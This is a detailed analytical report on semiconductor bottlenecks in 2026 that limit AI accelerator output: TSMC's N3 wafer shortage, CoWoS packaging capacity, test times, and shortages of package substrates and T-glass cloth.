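ASML is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet machines, so TSMC cannot buy them elsewhere when ASML delivers fewer than TSMC orders. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had announced the day before that it would expand its extreme-ultraviolet capacity for 2028. That is too late to help in 2027. ASML's newer "high-NA" machines, which print finer patterns, will not relieve the N3 shortage either. TSMC plans to adopt them from 2030, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript and summary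 of the company's October call. They also expose only half the usual area at a time, so a die as large as Nvidia's would need two exposures joined together.

Other tools are also arriving more slowly. Delivery times, previously three to six months, are now reportedly as long as eight, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, and TSMC has placed orders without its usual haggling over discounts. Cliff Hou, the company's deputy co-chief operating officer, said that by July its expected equipment needs had reached 1.9 times the original estimate. The spending budget rose far less. In January TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and in July it raised this to $60 billion to $64 billion, about 15% more at the midpoint. Wei said that part of the increase was inflation in tool prices. The most likely explanation is that many of the extra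 tools are for fabs that open in 2027 or later, so their cost will appear in later budgets.

TSMC's account of tool supply changed during the year. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said he expected no bottlenecks to expansion because the company orders well in advance. In October he again said that TSMC orders early, but he described equipment supply as tight. Cleanroom space looks like the tighter limit for now, since an eight-month tool delay is still much shorter than the two to four years it takes to build a fab. Tools could become the tighter limit when several new halls need equipping at once.

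TSMC can run its existing lines above their planned capacity, which allows for maintenance downtime, by delaying that maintenance, though not indefinitely. It also sends some process layers to other fabs, since not every step on an N3 wafer needs an N3 line. Chiam and colleagues expected effective use of N3 lines to exceed 100% in the second half of 2026. Running 5% above plan would add about 22,000 wafers a quarter, based on Epoch AI's estimate of late-2025 output.

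### How large the gap is

TSMC gives no figure for unmet demand. On the July call, an analyst suggested that demand for N3 and newer processes was 30% to 50% above supply and asked whether the gap was actually larger. Wei said only that it was "very big".

TSMC's forecasts of when supply will meet demand have moved later. CNAS reports that in April Wei expected this to happen in 2027. By October TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), on the Korean site iNews24. TSMC said this forecast allowed for its customers' finances and the electricity available to data centres. As a supplier, TSMC has reasons to sound confident, and technology shares in Asia were falling that day on doubts about AI spending. But it was also committing its own money, which makes the forecast more credible.

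N2 offers little relief. Mass production began in late 2025, and TSMC expects annual capacity to more than double in 2027, but customers have already booked it through 2028, according to CNAS. Phone makers are moving to N2, and AMD has chosen it for the main computing dies of its MI400. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that N3 and N2 were both still in short supply. Nvidia and Apple continued to dominate the allocation, while Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had recently obtained more N3 capacity.

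### Taking wafers from phones

In the short run, then, one buyer gets more N3 wafers mainly when another gets fewer. Chiam and colleagues saw phones as the likeliest source, because expensive memory was raising phone prices and depressing sales. They put phone makers' N3 use in 2026 at 437,000 wafers and worked out what a transfer would yield:

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s |
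|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,250 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The larger transfer implies about 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer. The smaller one appears to imply 4.6 only because its GPU count is rounded to 0.1 million. At 6.4 per wafer, its 21,850 wafers would make about 140,000 GPUs.

Six GPUs per wafer is surprisingly few. If Rubin's two dies are about as large as the B300's, a wafer has room for the dies of 30 GPUs, and enough for about 16 should be usable at the yields used earlier for the B300. The estimate may be low because it includes each GPU's share of processors, switches and other N3 chips, assumes a much lower yield, or counts wafers that TSMC starts too late in the year to become finished GPUs. Chiam and colleagues give no die count, yield or list of chips with the estimate, so readers can't reconstruct it from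 the published numbers. If it covers only the GPU dies, the transfer could allow more accelerators than they calculated.

Chips made from the freed wafers would also need memory. At 288 GB each, 0.7 million Rubin GPUs need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM. That would cost $3 billion at the HBM3E price used earlier, more than a quarter of the HBM market in the last quarter of 2025. The actual cost would be higher because Rubin uses the newer and more expensive HBM4.

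It is unclear how many wafers phone makers have given up. They based their 2026 orders on a small expected rise in phone sales, while analysts cited by CNAS expected the market to shrink by 13%. A 13% cut in N3 orders would free about 57,000 wafers, enough for roughly 360,000 Rubin GPUs at Chiam and colleagues' rate. But N3 goes into expensive phones, whose buyers are probably less sensitive to memory prices. TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 10% in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that phone makers did not give up a large amount of capacity, although some of that revenue came from N2.

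### Other places to make the chips

A designer who cannot get wafers from TSMC has two alternatives, Samsung and Intel. Samsung has won work on Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which TSMC will also make, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. The US government backs Intel, so Intel's customers can expect political goodwill. Chiam and colleagues report these developments without production dates or wafer volumes, and Samsung's 5.9% share of foundry revenue does not suggest a large shift away from TSMC so far.

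Wei argues that switching foundries takes about five years, because a customer has to learn the new process, make test chips, and then wait for capacity and for production to ramp up. He has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from leaving TSMC. Tesla's arrangement shows that a designer can prepare a chip for two foundries if it plans for both from the start, but that does not help a company whose finished design works only on TSMC's N3.

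Most of the new capacity with a firm date is therefore TSMC's own:

| Plant | Planned volume production | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New N3 fab, Tainan | First half of 2027 | 张 |
| Second Arizona fab, N3 | Third quarter of 2027 | Observer |
| Additional N3 fab, Tainan | First half of 2028 | 张 |
| Second Japanese fab, N3 | 2028 | 张 |
| Third Arizona fab | 2028 at the earliest | 周 |
| Terafab, the chip project of Tesla and SpaceX | Second half of 2028 | Observer |

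TSMC gave no wafer volumes for these dates. Making an accelerator from a blank wafer takes about half a year, and a new fab starts with small volumes, so the second Arizona fab will add few accelerators before 2028.

The first Arizona fab already makes 4-nanometre chips, the generation that the B300 uses. In July TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the money would pay for perhaps four or more additional fabs, including packaging plants, but gave no schedule. CNAS reported in May that customers had booked all the capacity of the fourth Arizona fab before TSMC had broken ground on it.

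Terafab is the least certain entry. Elon Musk aims to make a test chip in May or June 2027 but has acknowledged considerable uncertainty about the schedule. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any shared factory, but Musk intends Terafab to run its own. TSMC has sent teams to Texas to look at sites for a plant.

### Did TSMC build too little?

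Chiam and colleagues say that AI demand caught TSMC unprepared. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's yearly capital spending passed its previous peak only in 2025. CNAS adds that spending in 2023 and 2024 was below the 2022 level, and attributes part of the shortage to the company's caution. The timing supports this, since a fab begun in early 2024 would have opened between early 2026 and early 2028, when TSMC's customers needed it.

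TSMC argues in its defence that customers' forecasts are poor guides. If three chip designers each sincerely expect to win half of the same market, a foundry that builds for all three will have 50% too much capacity. "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth," Wei said in July. He had told investors in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and the double-ordering after the pandemic gave him reason to be. TSMC now sends its own staff to check the construction and power supply of American data centres.

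TSMC also relied on a rule of thumb that failed for N3. In the past, it usually stopped adding capacity to a node after reaching its target, because customers would move on to the next node. The four big AI designers used only about 7% of leading-edge wafers in 2024, so TSMC had little reason, based on its orders, to expect N3 to be an exception.

A rough calculation shows what caution costs. At TSMC's gross margin of about 66%, a wafer that sells for $100 costs $34 to make. Assume that TSMC loses the whole $34 if it builds the capacity and no customer comes. Building then pays on average if

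p × 66 > (1 − p) × 34,

where p is the probability that the demand arrives. That holds whenever p is above 34%. New lines cost more to run than old ones whose machines TSMC has already written off, and at a margin of 50% the threshold rises to 50%. Even so, a company that thought AI demand more likely than not would have built.

The calculation leaves out that a customer TSMC turns away mostly waits and buys later, because TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips. TSMC loses some time but little revenue, while the AI company goes without computing power. Caution therefore hurt TSMC much less than it hurt its customers, which probably explains the slow expansion better than a misreading of demand does. The argument that TSMC underinvested is weak for 2023, when AI orders were still small, and stronger for each year after that.

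TSMC has since changed course. In October it kept its 2026 budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported, and said it would spend more over the next three years than over the last three. It has nearly 20 fabs under way, up from four or five at a time in the past, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Analysts forecast that it will spend $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027. Most of that money will pay for wafers that reach customers in 2028 or later.

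## Is chip packaging still a bottleneck?

Packaging was the tightest step in the supply chain at the start of 2025, and it still held back some chip designers in late 2026. Every extra N3 wafer that TSMC makes for an AI designer also needs packaging capacity. But TSMC can add packaging lines faster than wafer fabs, so a packaging shortage should be easier to fix than a wafer shortage.

### How CoWoS works

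Each HBM3 stack exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 lines, compared with 64 for a module of DDR5, the ordinary memory in a server (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023, *AI Capacity Constraints*). A B300 has eight stacks, so it needs 8,192 data lines, plus others for power and control.

An ordinary package substrate has no room for them. A stack is 11 mm wide, so if its 1,024 lines all leave through one side in a single layer, each line and the gap beside it get about 11 micrometres. Wires on a substrate typically need 20 micrometres or more, while wires on silicon need only one or two. The contacts under the stack are also too close together, at roughly 55 micrometres apart compared with about 130 on an ordinary package. TSMC therefore puts an interposer between the chips and the substrate:

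1. TSMC etches deep holes into a blank wafer, fills them with copper and prints fine wiring on top. Each section of this wafer will become one interposer.
2. It places tested processor dies and HBM stacks on the wafer and bonds them to the wiring with tiny solder bumps. This is the "chip on wafer" part of the name.
3. It fills the gaps with resin and grinds the wafer from behind until it is about 100 micrometres thick, roughly like a sheet of paper. The grinding exposes the copper in the holes.
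4. It adds larger solder bumps underneath, cuts the wafer into separate assemblies and mounts each one on a package substrate.

In CoWoS-S, the original version, each interposer is a single piece of silicon. A lithography machine can print at most 26 mm by 33 mm (858 square millimetres) in one exposure, an area called the reticle limit. TSMC makes larger interposers by joining several exposures. Patel and colleagues reported that the interposer in AMD's MI300 had reached 3.5 times the limit. They thought single-piece interposers could not get much larger, because such thin silicon can crack or peel apart during processing.

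CoWoS-L replaces the large silicon sheet with a mostly organic interposer that has coarser wiring, and uses small silicon bridges only where two dies need dense connections. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use this version. According to Epoch AI, CoWoS-L yields were poor at first, but a change to one of the printing masks had solved the main problem by late 2024.

### Bigger packages, fewer per wafer

TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the reticle limit and is developing versions nine and fourteen times the limit, Wei said in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. Larger packages can hold more processor dies and memory, but fewer of them fit on a wafer. The table uses the same wafer and square grid as the earlier B300 example.

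| Interposer | Area | Most that area alone allows | Number that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 (3 times the limit) | 2,570 mm² | 26 | 16 |
| 5 times | 4,290 mm² | 15 | 12 |
| 9 times | 7,720 mm² | 8 | 5 |
| 14 times | 12,010 mm² | 5 | 2 |

Only two interposers of fourteen times the reticle limit fit on a wafer. They cover 35% of it, and TSMC discards the rest. A designer who moves from five times the limit to nine needs more than twice as many CoWoS wafers to make the same number of packages. As interposers get larger, accelerator output therefore grows more slowly than wafer capacity.

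Square panels waste less area than round wafers. A panel 300 mm on each side has 27% more area than a 300 mm wafer but would hold four of the largest packages instead of two. TSMC calls its panel method CoPoS, and TrendForce reported that the company was aiming for pilot production in mid-2027. If trials succeed, Morgan Stanley expects capacity of 50,000 to 100,000 panels a month in 2028, according to *大摩：2028年AI半導體支出增幅將高於CSP資本支出增幅 看好二台廠*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. That looks optimistic, since CoWoS capacity took two years, to the end of 2025, to grow by a similar amount with a process that already worked.

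Failures also cost more as packages grow, because TSMC cannot easily take a bonded assembly apart and reuse the pieces. At the prices and yields used earlier, a B300 contains about $4,320 of HBM and $970 of processor dies. Packaging adds about $1,060, using Epoch AI's price of $17,000 for a CoWoS-L wafer. A failed package wastes about $5,300 of good parts as well as the cost of packaging them. At a packaging yield of 90%, one package fails for every nine that work, which adds around $700 to the cost of each good one. At 98%, the extra cost is about $130, and the same lines produce 9% more working packages than at 90%.

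Yields seem to be near the upper figure, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, May 2026). Epoch AI's packaging price may be too high, since TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026) cited an average of about $10,000 a wafer. At that price, packaging costs about $630 per B300, and memory still makes up most of the loss.

### How much capacity TSMC has

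Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. In October 2024, TechPowerUp relayed a supply-chain report that TSMC would reach 80,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of that year is 6% to 19% lower.

Estimates for later years differ more widely. Epoch AI's range for the end of 2026, drawn from the trade outlets SemiWiki and DigiTimes, is the lowest. In March, Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market researcher IDC, wrote that TSMC had raised its target. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, cited market talk in July. By October, Taiwan's *China Times* had a still higher figure for 2026 from supply-chain sources, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?*

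| Who made or reported the estimate | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiWiki and DigiTimes, used by Epoch AI | 90,000–110,000 | | |
| Industry estimates cited by TrendForce, reported by Tom's Hardware | over 106,000 | 227,000 | |
| Zeng, IDC | 125,000 | | |
| *China Times*, reported by Asianet Newsable | over 130,000 | over 200,000 | |
| Chen, DIGITIMES | | at least 200,000 | |
| Morgan Stanley, reported by 聯合新聞網 | 130,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 |

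Some of the disagreement about 2026 may come from timing. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to 130,000 during the year, the average would be 100,000, close to the figure that TrendForce cited. The three forecasts near 200,000 for 2027 are probably not independent, since newspapers and bank analysts talk to many of the same suppliers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

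The difference between the 2027 estimates matters more. DIGITIMES's researchers expect customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers from TSMC that year, about 180,000 a month, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If monthly capacity climbs steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 over the year, TSMC will average 165,000 and fall 8% short. If it climbs to 227,000, the average will be 178,500, nearly enough to meet demand. A miss as large as the one in 2025 would bring the shortage back.

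TSMC's own forecast does not show which 2027 target is right. In May the company said CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about nineteenfold, but it did not publish the starting figure. A target of 200,000 wafers a month implies at most 10,600 in 2022, and a target of 227,000 implies at most 12,000. Either would fit with the 13,000 to 16,000 in 2023.

### Easing in March, tight in July

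Chiam and colleagues called packaging "tight but easing" in March. In July, Wei told analysts on TSMC's earnings call that it was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported the same assessment. Reports in October described longer waits for tools and a plan to raise CoWoS prices by 10% to 20%.

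The way TSMC plans its packaging makes these views easier to reconcile. Chiam and colleagues argued that TSMC sizes its packaging lines to fit the N3 wafers it expects to have, because a line with no dies to package earns nothing. Packaging capacity then looks adequate next to the worse shortage of wafers. But this approach leaves TSMC with little spare capacity, so a modest rise in wafers, or in the number of chips that need CoWoS, would leave it short of packaging.

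In the earlier B300 example, each processor wafer needed about 1.1 CoWoS wafers. Zeng put TSMC's N3 target at 165,000 wafers a month. If AI chips took 70% of that instead of 60%, their designers would have 16,500 more wafers a month. At the B300 ratio, they would need about 18,600 more CoWoS wafers to use them, equal to 14% of a monthly capacity of 130,000. The true figure could be lower because some AI-related N3 chips, such as network switches, may not go through CoWoS.

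Pressure on packaging probably increased during 2026. TSMC was getting more N3 wafers out of its existing fabs, and general-purpose server processors had also begun to need advanced packaging. AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, for example, are both made of several small dies that need dense connections. Yang (2026) reported in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expected such processors to raise AMD's share of CoWoS capacity in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's.

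Wei made his remark when an analyst asked about Intel's competing packaging method. He welcomed it because customers could get more of their TSMC wafers packaged, and wafers bring in most of TSMC's revenue. He would have had little reason to welcome a competitor if TSMC's own packaging lines had spare capacity. Advanced wafers were also in short supply, and they may still have been the tighter limit for chips that need N3, such as Rubin.

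The clearest sign of a packaging shortage is a stockpile of unpackaged dies, and there was one in 2023. TSMC's 5-nanometre lines ran below 70% of capacity, and Nvidia ordered wafers well before anyone could package them. Patel and colleagues reported that TSMC held these wafers nearly finished, in what the industry calls a die bank, until packaging lines had room. The evidence for 2026 is less direct and consists mainly of Wei's statements, the reported price rise and the orders that went to other packagers.

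Chen reported in July that packaging tools took at least seven to nine months to arrive, much less time than a new fab takes. TSMC had not yet divided its orders among the toolmakers, so even tools it ordered that month would arrive between February and April 2027 at the earliest.

Factory space is becoming a constraint too. A packaging plant that TSMC opened in 2023 had room for about a million wafers a year, or 83,000 a month, across CoWoS and related methods. By the end of 2025, CoWoS alone was close to that. Morgan Stanley expects most of the growth in 2028 to come from new plants in Arizona. Until they open, TSMC has to fly wafers made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*, so American customers still depend on Taiwan even with a fab in Arizona.

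### Testing takes longer

Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

The number of packages that a group of test machines can check is

packages tested = machine hours available ÷ hours per package.

Machines that could test 700 Hopper chips in a day would therefore test only 175 to 233 Blackwells, or 100 Rubins at the longest reported time. Replacing each Blackwell with a Rubin would then take 1.75 to 2.3 times as many machine hours. Test times could fall as engineers learn which checks they can drop. The figures come from supply-chain sources and don't measure how busy the machines are, so they show a rising need for testers but don't prove that testing already limits output.

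### Who else can package the chips

Packaging firms that don't make chips, called outsourced assembly and test companies, have taken on some of the work. Nvidia used Amkor, an American company, for H200s meant for China. DIGITIMES's researchers expect Amkor and its larger Taiwanese competitor ASE to need the equivalent of 466,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026. That would be about 18% of the total for the two companies and TSMC. ASE could reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and Amkor 20,000. Much of the work will be Venice and Vera processors, which leaves more of TSMC's lines free for accelerators.

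Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB) places small silicon bridges directly in the organic substrate, so the package needs no interposer and its size isn't limited by a round wafer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in July that EMIB-T was meeting its yield and reliability targets and that Intel was preparing for customers to increase production in 2027. Analysts quoted in 聯合新聞網's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* put Intel's capacity at the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. Even the 2028 figure is only about a sixth of what they expect from TSMC.

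A designer who chooses EMIB also takes a risk, because no customer has yet used EMIB-T for an accelerator in large volumes. In October Wei told an analyst that TSMC would help customers who had chosen EMIB-T and then could not get enough of it. But TSMC's own lines are full, so helping them would probably take capacity away from someone else. The designer would also have to rework the package, because the chips would sit on an interposer instead of on bridges in the substrate.

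TSMC is also outsourcing parts of the process. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, agreed in October to make silicon interposers for CoWoS in the United States under a five-year contract worth $2 billion, or $400 million a year. It plans to increase production in the first half of 2028. If an interposer wafer sold for $2,000, a guess based on the $10,000 price of a whole CoWoS wafer, the contract would cover about 17,000 wafers a month. Outsourcing them would free some of TSMC's tools and cleanroom space, but TSMC or another packager would still have to bond the dies, so the deal would not relieve a shortage of bonding or test machines.

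### Google's smaller TPU forecast

Google is the most specific example of a chip designer running short of packaging. CNAS reported that analysts cut their forecast for Google's 2026 TPU output from four million to three million because CoWoS was in short supply. Google has not confirmed either number. Even the lower forecast assumes very fast growth. Epoch AI estimated that Google shipped 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, so it would have to average about 850,000 in each remaining quarter to reach three million, and almost 1.2 million to reach four million.

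The missing million TPUs would have needed roughly 64,000 CoWoS wafers, assuming that a TPU takes up about as much interposer as a B300 and that 97% of packages work. That is about 5% of a year's output at an average of 100,000 wafers a month, so the cut probably had more to do with how TSMC divides its capacity than with the total. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 59% of CoWoS supply in 2025 and Google about 13%. A company that plans to grow quickly from a small allocation has to take lines that others have already reserved. Google's newest TPUs also need N3 wafers, so more packaging alone might not have restored the full million.

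Google's position may improve in 2027. DIGITIMES researchers expect Broadcom and MediaTek, which help design its TPUs, to need 393,000 CoWoS wafers between them that year. Google's chips used about 81,000 in 2025, though Broadcom and MediaTek also have other customers. Some of Amazon's Trainium3 chips should use EMIB from the first half of 2027. Google is not due to move to EMIB-T until the first half of 2028, with its ninth-generation TPU.

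## Why are package substrates and their materials in short supply?

TSMC cannot finish an accelerator without a package substrate to mount it on. In late 2026, Intel disclosed that a substrate shortage was keeping it from filling orders for server processors, and Nvidia agreed to pay suppliers billions of dollars for more capacity.

### How a substrate is built

As well as fanning the package's tiny contacts out to the circuit board, a substrate delivers power and keeps the package stiff, as Tom's Hardware's *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026* (2026) explained. Manufacturers build it outwards from the middle:

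1. They start with a core, a rigid sheet of resin with glass cloth inside.
2. They press insulating film, usually Ajinomoto's, onto the core.
3. They drill microscopic holes through the film with a laser, down to the copper below.
4. They add a very thin conducting layer, print the wiring pattern with light, and plate copper onto the pattern. Copper in the holes connects the new wires to the layer beneath.
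5. They press on the next sheet of film and start again.

A "10-X-10" substrate has ten of these layers on each side of the core. Manufacturers must finish each layer before starting the next, and every layer needs another pass through the same presses, lasers and plating lines. The amount of film a substrate needs therefore depends on its area multiplied by its number of layers, and so, roughly, does the machine time.

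### What a bigger package costs in capacity

Ibiden, which makes substrates for Nvidia and Intel, expects its most advanced substrates to grow from 90 mm a side with ten layers on each face in 2026 to 130 mm a side with fourteen layers on each face from 2030. Suppose it builds them on square panels 510 mm a side and cuts them apart at the end. If any defect ruins a substrate and defects occur at a constant rate of about 1.4 per square metre of film, the yield formula used earlier for dies applies, with total film area in place of die area.

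| | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the substrate | 90 mm | 110 mm | 130 mm |
| Layers, both faces together | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Film in one substrate | 0.16 m² | 0.29 m² | 0.47 m² |
| Substrates per panel | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| Yield | 80% | 67% | 52% |
| Panel layers processed per good substrate | 1.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

The film in each substrate roughly triples by 2030, but the work needed to make each good one rises sixfold, because fewer fit on a panel and more of them fail. The film bought per good substrate would also rise sixfold, since the manufacturer has to cover the whole panel. Ibiden will presumably reduce its defect rate as it gains experience, but even if it kept yield at 80%, each good substrate would take 3.9 times as much work as in 2026.

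Ajinomoto expects packages to grow more slowly, to about 120 mm on a side from 2031. (Tom's Hardware gives Ajinomoto's sizes in square millimetres, but they must be side lengths, because a package of 120 square millimetres would be much smaller than a single Nvidia die.) Manufacturers are also making the wires finer. Nan Ya PCB of Taiwan plans to shrink a wire and the gap beside it from 21 micrometres to 13 by early 2027, which leaves less room for error in each layer.

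The weak PC market gives little relief because PC chips use much simpler substrates than server chips. Server substrates have more than four times the area and more than twice the layers, according to Kim (2026), *업계 1위 일본이 움직였다*, an article in a Korean business daily. Each one therefore contains at least eight times as much film. If PC makers order 100 fewer substrates, the freed capacity is enough for about 12 server substrates at most, and older lines may not be able to make such complicated ones.

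Large substrates are also hard to keep flat. Assembly heats the package to around 250 °C, and the materials shrink by different amounts as they cool. Silicon typically shrinks by about 3 parts per million per degree and an organic board by about 15. If the package cooled by 225 degrees, the board under a 50 mm interposer would shrink 0.135 mm more than the silicon if nothing held it back, roughly the distance between two contacts on an ordinary package. The package bends instead, which can break solder joints. Organic substrates reportedly become too warped to use beyond about 120 mm a side, and Ibiden's roadmap includes substrates larger than that from around 2030.

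### The film and the glass cloth

Unimicron, Ibiden and Shinko, another Japanese company, have about three-quarters of the substrate market by most estimates. Ibiden's market share understates its importance to AI. Kim reported in February that Ibiden had supplied the substrates for all of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from Hopper to Rubin.

Ajinomoto reportedly has 95% or more of the market for the insulating film used in package substrates, and its nearest competitor, Sekisui Chemical, has a low single-digit share. That makes the film a chokepoint, but the reports of shortage in 2026 mostly concern another material, glass cloth.

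T-glass stiffens the substrate and expands little when heated, so it reduces warping. Its main producer is Nittobo, a Japanese textile and glass company, and Nvidia, Google and Amazon are competing for its cloth, according to TrendForce. In November 2025, DIGITIMES reported that Taiwanese substrate makers expected to get 10% to 20% less T-glass than they would need in 2026. In June 2026, *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) described low-expansion cloth as one of the two kinds in shortest supply.

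Nittobo has raised its plans for T-glass production several times. It first announced 15 billion yen of spending to triple capacity (Wang and Strom, *Nittobo to triple T-Glass cloth capacity by 2027*). By August 2026 it had committed 80 billion yen to semiconductor materials, and its president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said that even three times the capacity "will not be enough" (TrendForce, *Nittobo Says Planned 3× T-Glass Capacity Expansion May Still Fall Short*). At that point it aimed to triple capacity by March 2029. The earlier date of 2027 was probably when the new lines would start, not when they would reach full output, though the plan may also have slipped. In November Nittobo added 20 billion yen and aimed for 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029 (Li 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). On the usual Japanese calendar,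 that year ends in March 2030.

A rough estimate for Nvidia alone shows why Hayashi might be right. Fubon Research expects Nvidia to supply 12.4 million data-centre GPUs in 2028, up from 8.2 million in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. If all their substrates grew from 90 mm to 110 mm a side, as on Ibiden's roadmap, the total substrate area in 2028 would be 2.3 times that in 2026. Not every Nvidia GPU will use the largest substrate, but Google, Amazon, AMD and Intel also need T-glass.

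Nan Ya Plastics of Taiwan is also due to weave 20% of Nittobo's specialty cloth by 2027, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Expands Glass-Fiber Output with Nan Ya* (2025). This will increase the cloth supply only if Nittobo can make enough yarn for the extra looms.

### Why a cheap material can stop an expensive chip

T-glass is in the same position as gallium in Akimitsu's example. It makes up a tiny part of an accelerator's cost, so a chip designer would gladly pay several times the normal price for it. But higher prices won't increase the supply of cloth until Nittobo has built the lines to make it.

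Even when prices are high, a small supplier takes a large risk by building more capacity. Nittobo's electronic-materials business, which includes T-glass, had sales of 49.3 billion yen (about $310 million) in the year to March 2026, according to a company profile by Envalith. Nvidia's data-centre business took in roughly that much every six hours in its latest quarter. The 80 billion yen that Nittobo has committed is more than a year and a half of the unit's sales. If AI demand fell, Nittobo would be left with idle lines, and if it held up, most of the profit from each additional accelerator would go to the chip designer and its other suppliers. Nittobo therefore has good reason to build less than its customers would like, unless they share the risk.

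### What Intel disclosed

The most direct evidence of a substrate shortage comes from Intel, which in October 2025 blamed an industry-wide shortage for part of its trouble supplying processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel hamstrung by supply shortages across its business, including production capacity* (2025). In July 2026, Intel (2026) said it was "meaningfully increasing" its investment in equipment, cleanroom space and substrates. In its third-quarter report to the US securities regulator, it then said that substrate shortages had prevented it from fully meeting demand for data-centre processors. Intel expected shortages of substrates and memory to last through 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market's new bottleneck*.

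After the quarter ended, Intel signed two substrate agreements with estimated commitments of $5.3 billion to $6.1 billion, of which it plans to pay about $3.3 billion by the end of 2027. Its whole data-centre and AI business had revenue of $7.3 billion in the third quarter. The disclosure is stronger evidence of a shortage than an executive's complaint at a conference, because a company can face lawsuits over false statements in a securities filing and because Intel plans to spend so much on substrates.

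Besides substrates, Intel was short of wafer capacity for Granite Rapids, its main new server processor, and extra capacity in Ireland will not come online until the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs* (2026). Some models may have lacked wafers while others lacked substrates, and Intel has not published how many sales it lost to each shortage. Intel hopes its suppliers can raise substrate capacity by 40% in the second half of 2027, according to Multiplayer.it's *Intel sposta parte della produzione di CPU dai PC ai server* (2026).

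The disclosure also concerns server processors, not accelerators. No large accelerator designer has made a comparable statement, so the evidence that substrates limit accelerator output is weaker. Still, both kinds of chip need large, many-layered substrates from the same few manufacturers. Wider use of Intel's EMIB packaging, which embeds bridges in the substrate, would add to the load on these manufacturers.

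### Customers pay for the factories

Nvidia's spending is the best sign that the substrate shortage puts accelerators at risk. In October it set out to raise the substrate capacity for its products 2.5 times over three years, with Ibiden, Unimicron and a new supplier, Samsung Electro-Mechanics (The Korea Times, *Nvidia adds Samsung Electro-Mechanics to substrate supply chain*, 2026). Nvidia is paying Ibiden billions of dollars in advance to help triple capacity at its plant in Ono, in central Japan (Mynavi News, *NVIDIA、AI半導体の基板生産能力を2.5倍に*, 2026). If each substrate costs $200, which is a guess, substrates for the 8.2 million GPUs that Fubon expects for 2026 would cost $1.6 billion. Nvidia probably wouldn't pay one supplier more than that in advance if it could simply order the parts.

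Even a 2.5-fold increase may be too little. If GPU numbers rise as Fubon expects and substrates follow Ibiden's roadmap, the amount of film in Nvidia's GPU substrates will grow about 2.7 times between 2026 and 2028, not counting switches and other chips. Nvidia has not said whether its target is for the number of substrates or for their total area and layers. If it is only for the number, the target is well above what its GPUs would need under these forecasts.

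Samsung Electro-Mechanics (2026) said it and Nvidia would jointly invest in production lines dedicated to Nvidia in the South Korean cities of Sejong and Busan. In November, Nvidia also made an agreement with Kinsus of Taiwan, which plans to expand its Nvidia-only capacity more than 3.5 times. Intel's finance chief, Dave Zinsner, said the company is asking its own customers for cash to support suppliers' investments (MarketBeat, *Intel Sees Data Center Chip Shortage Lasting Into 2027 Despite Capacity Push*, 2026).

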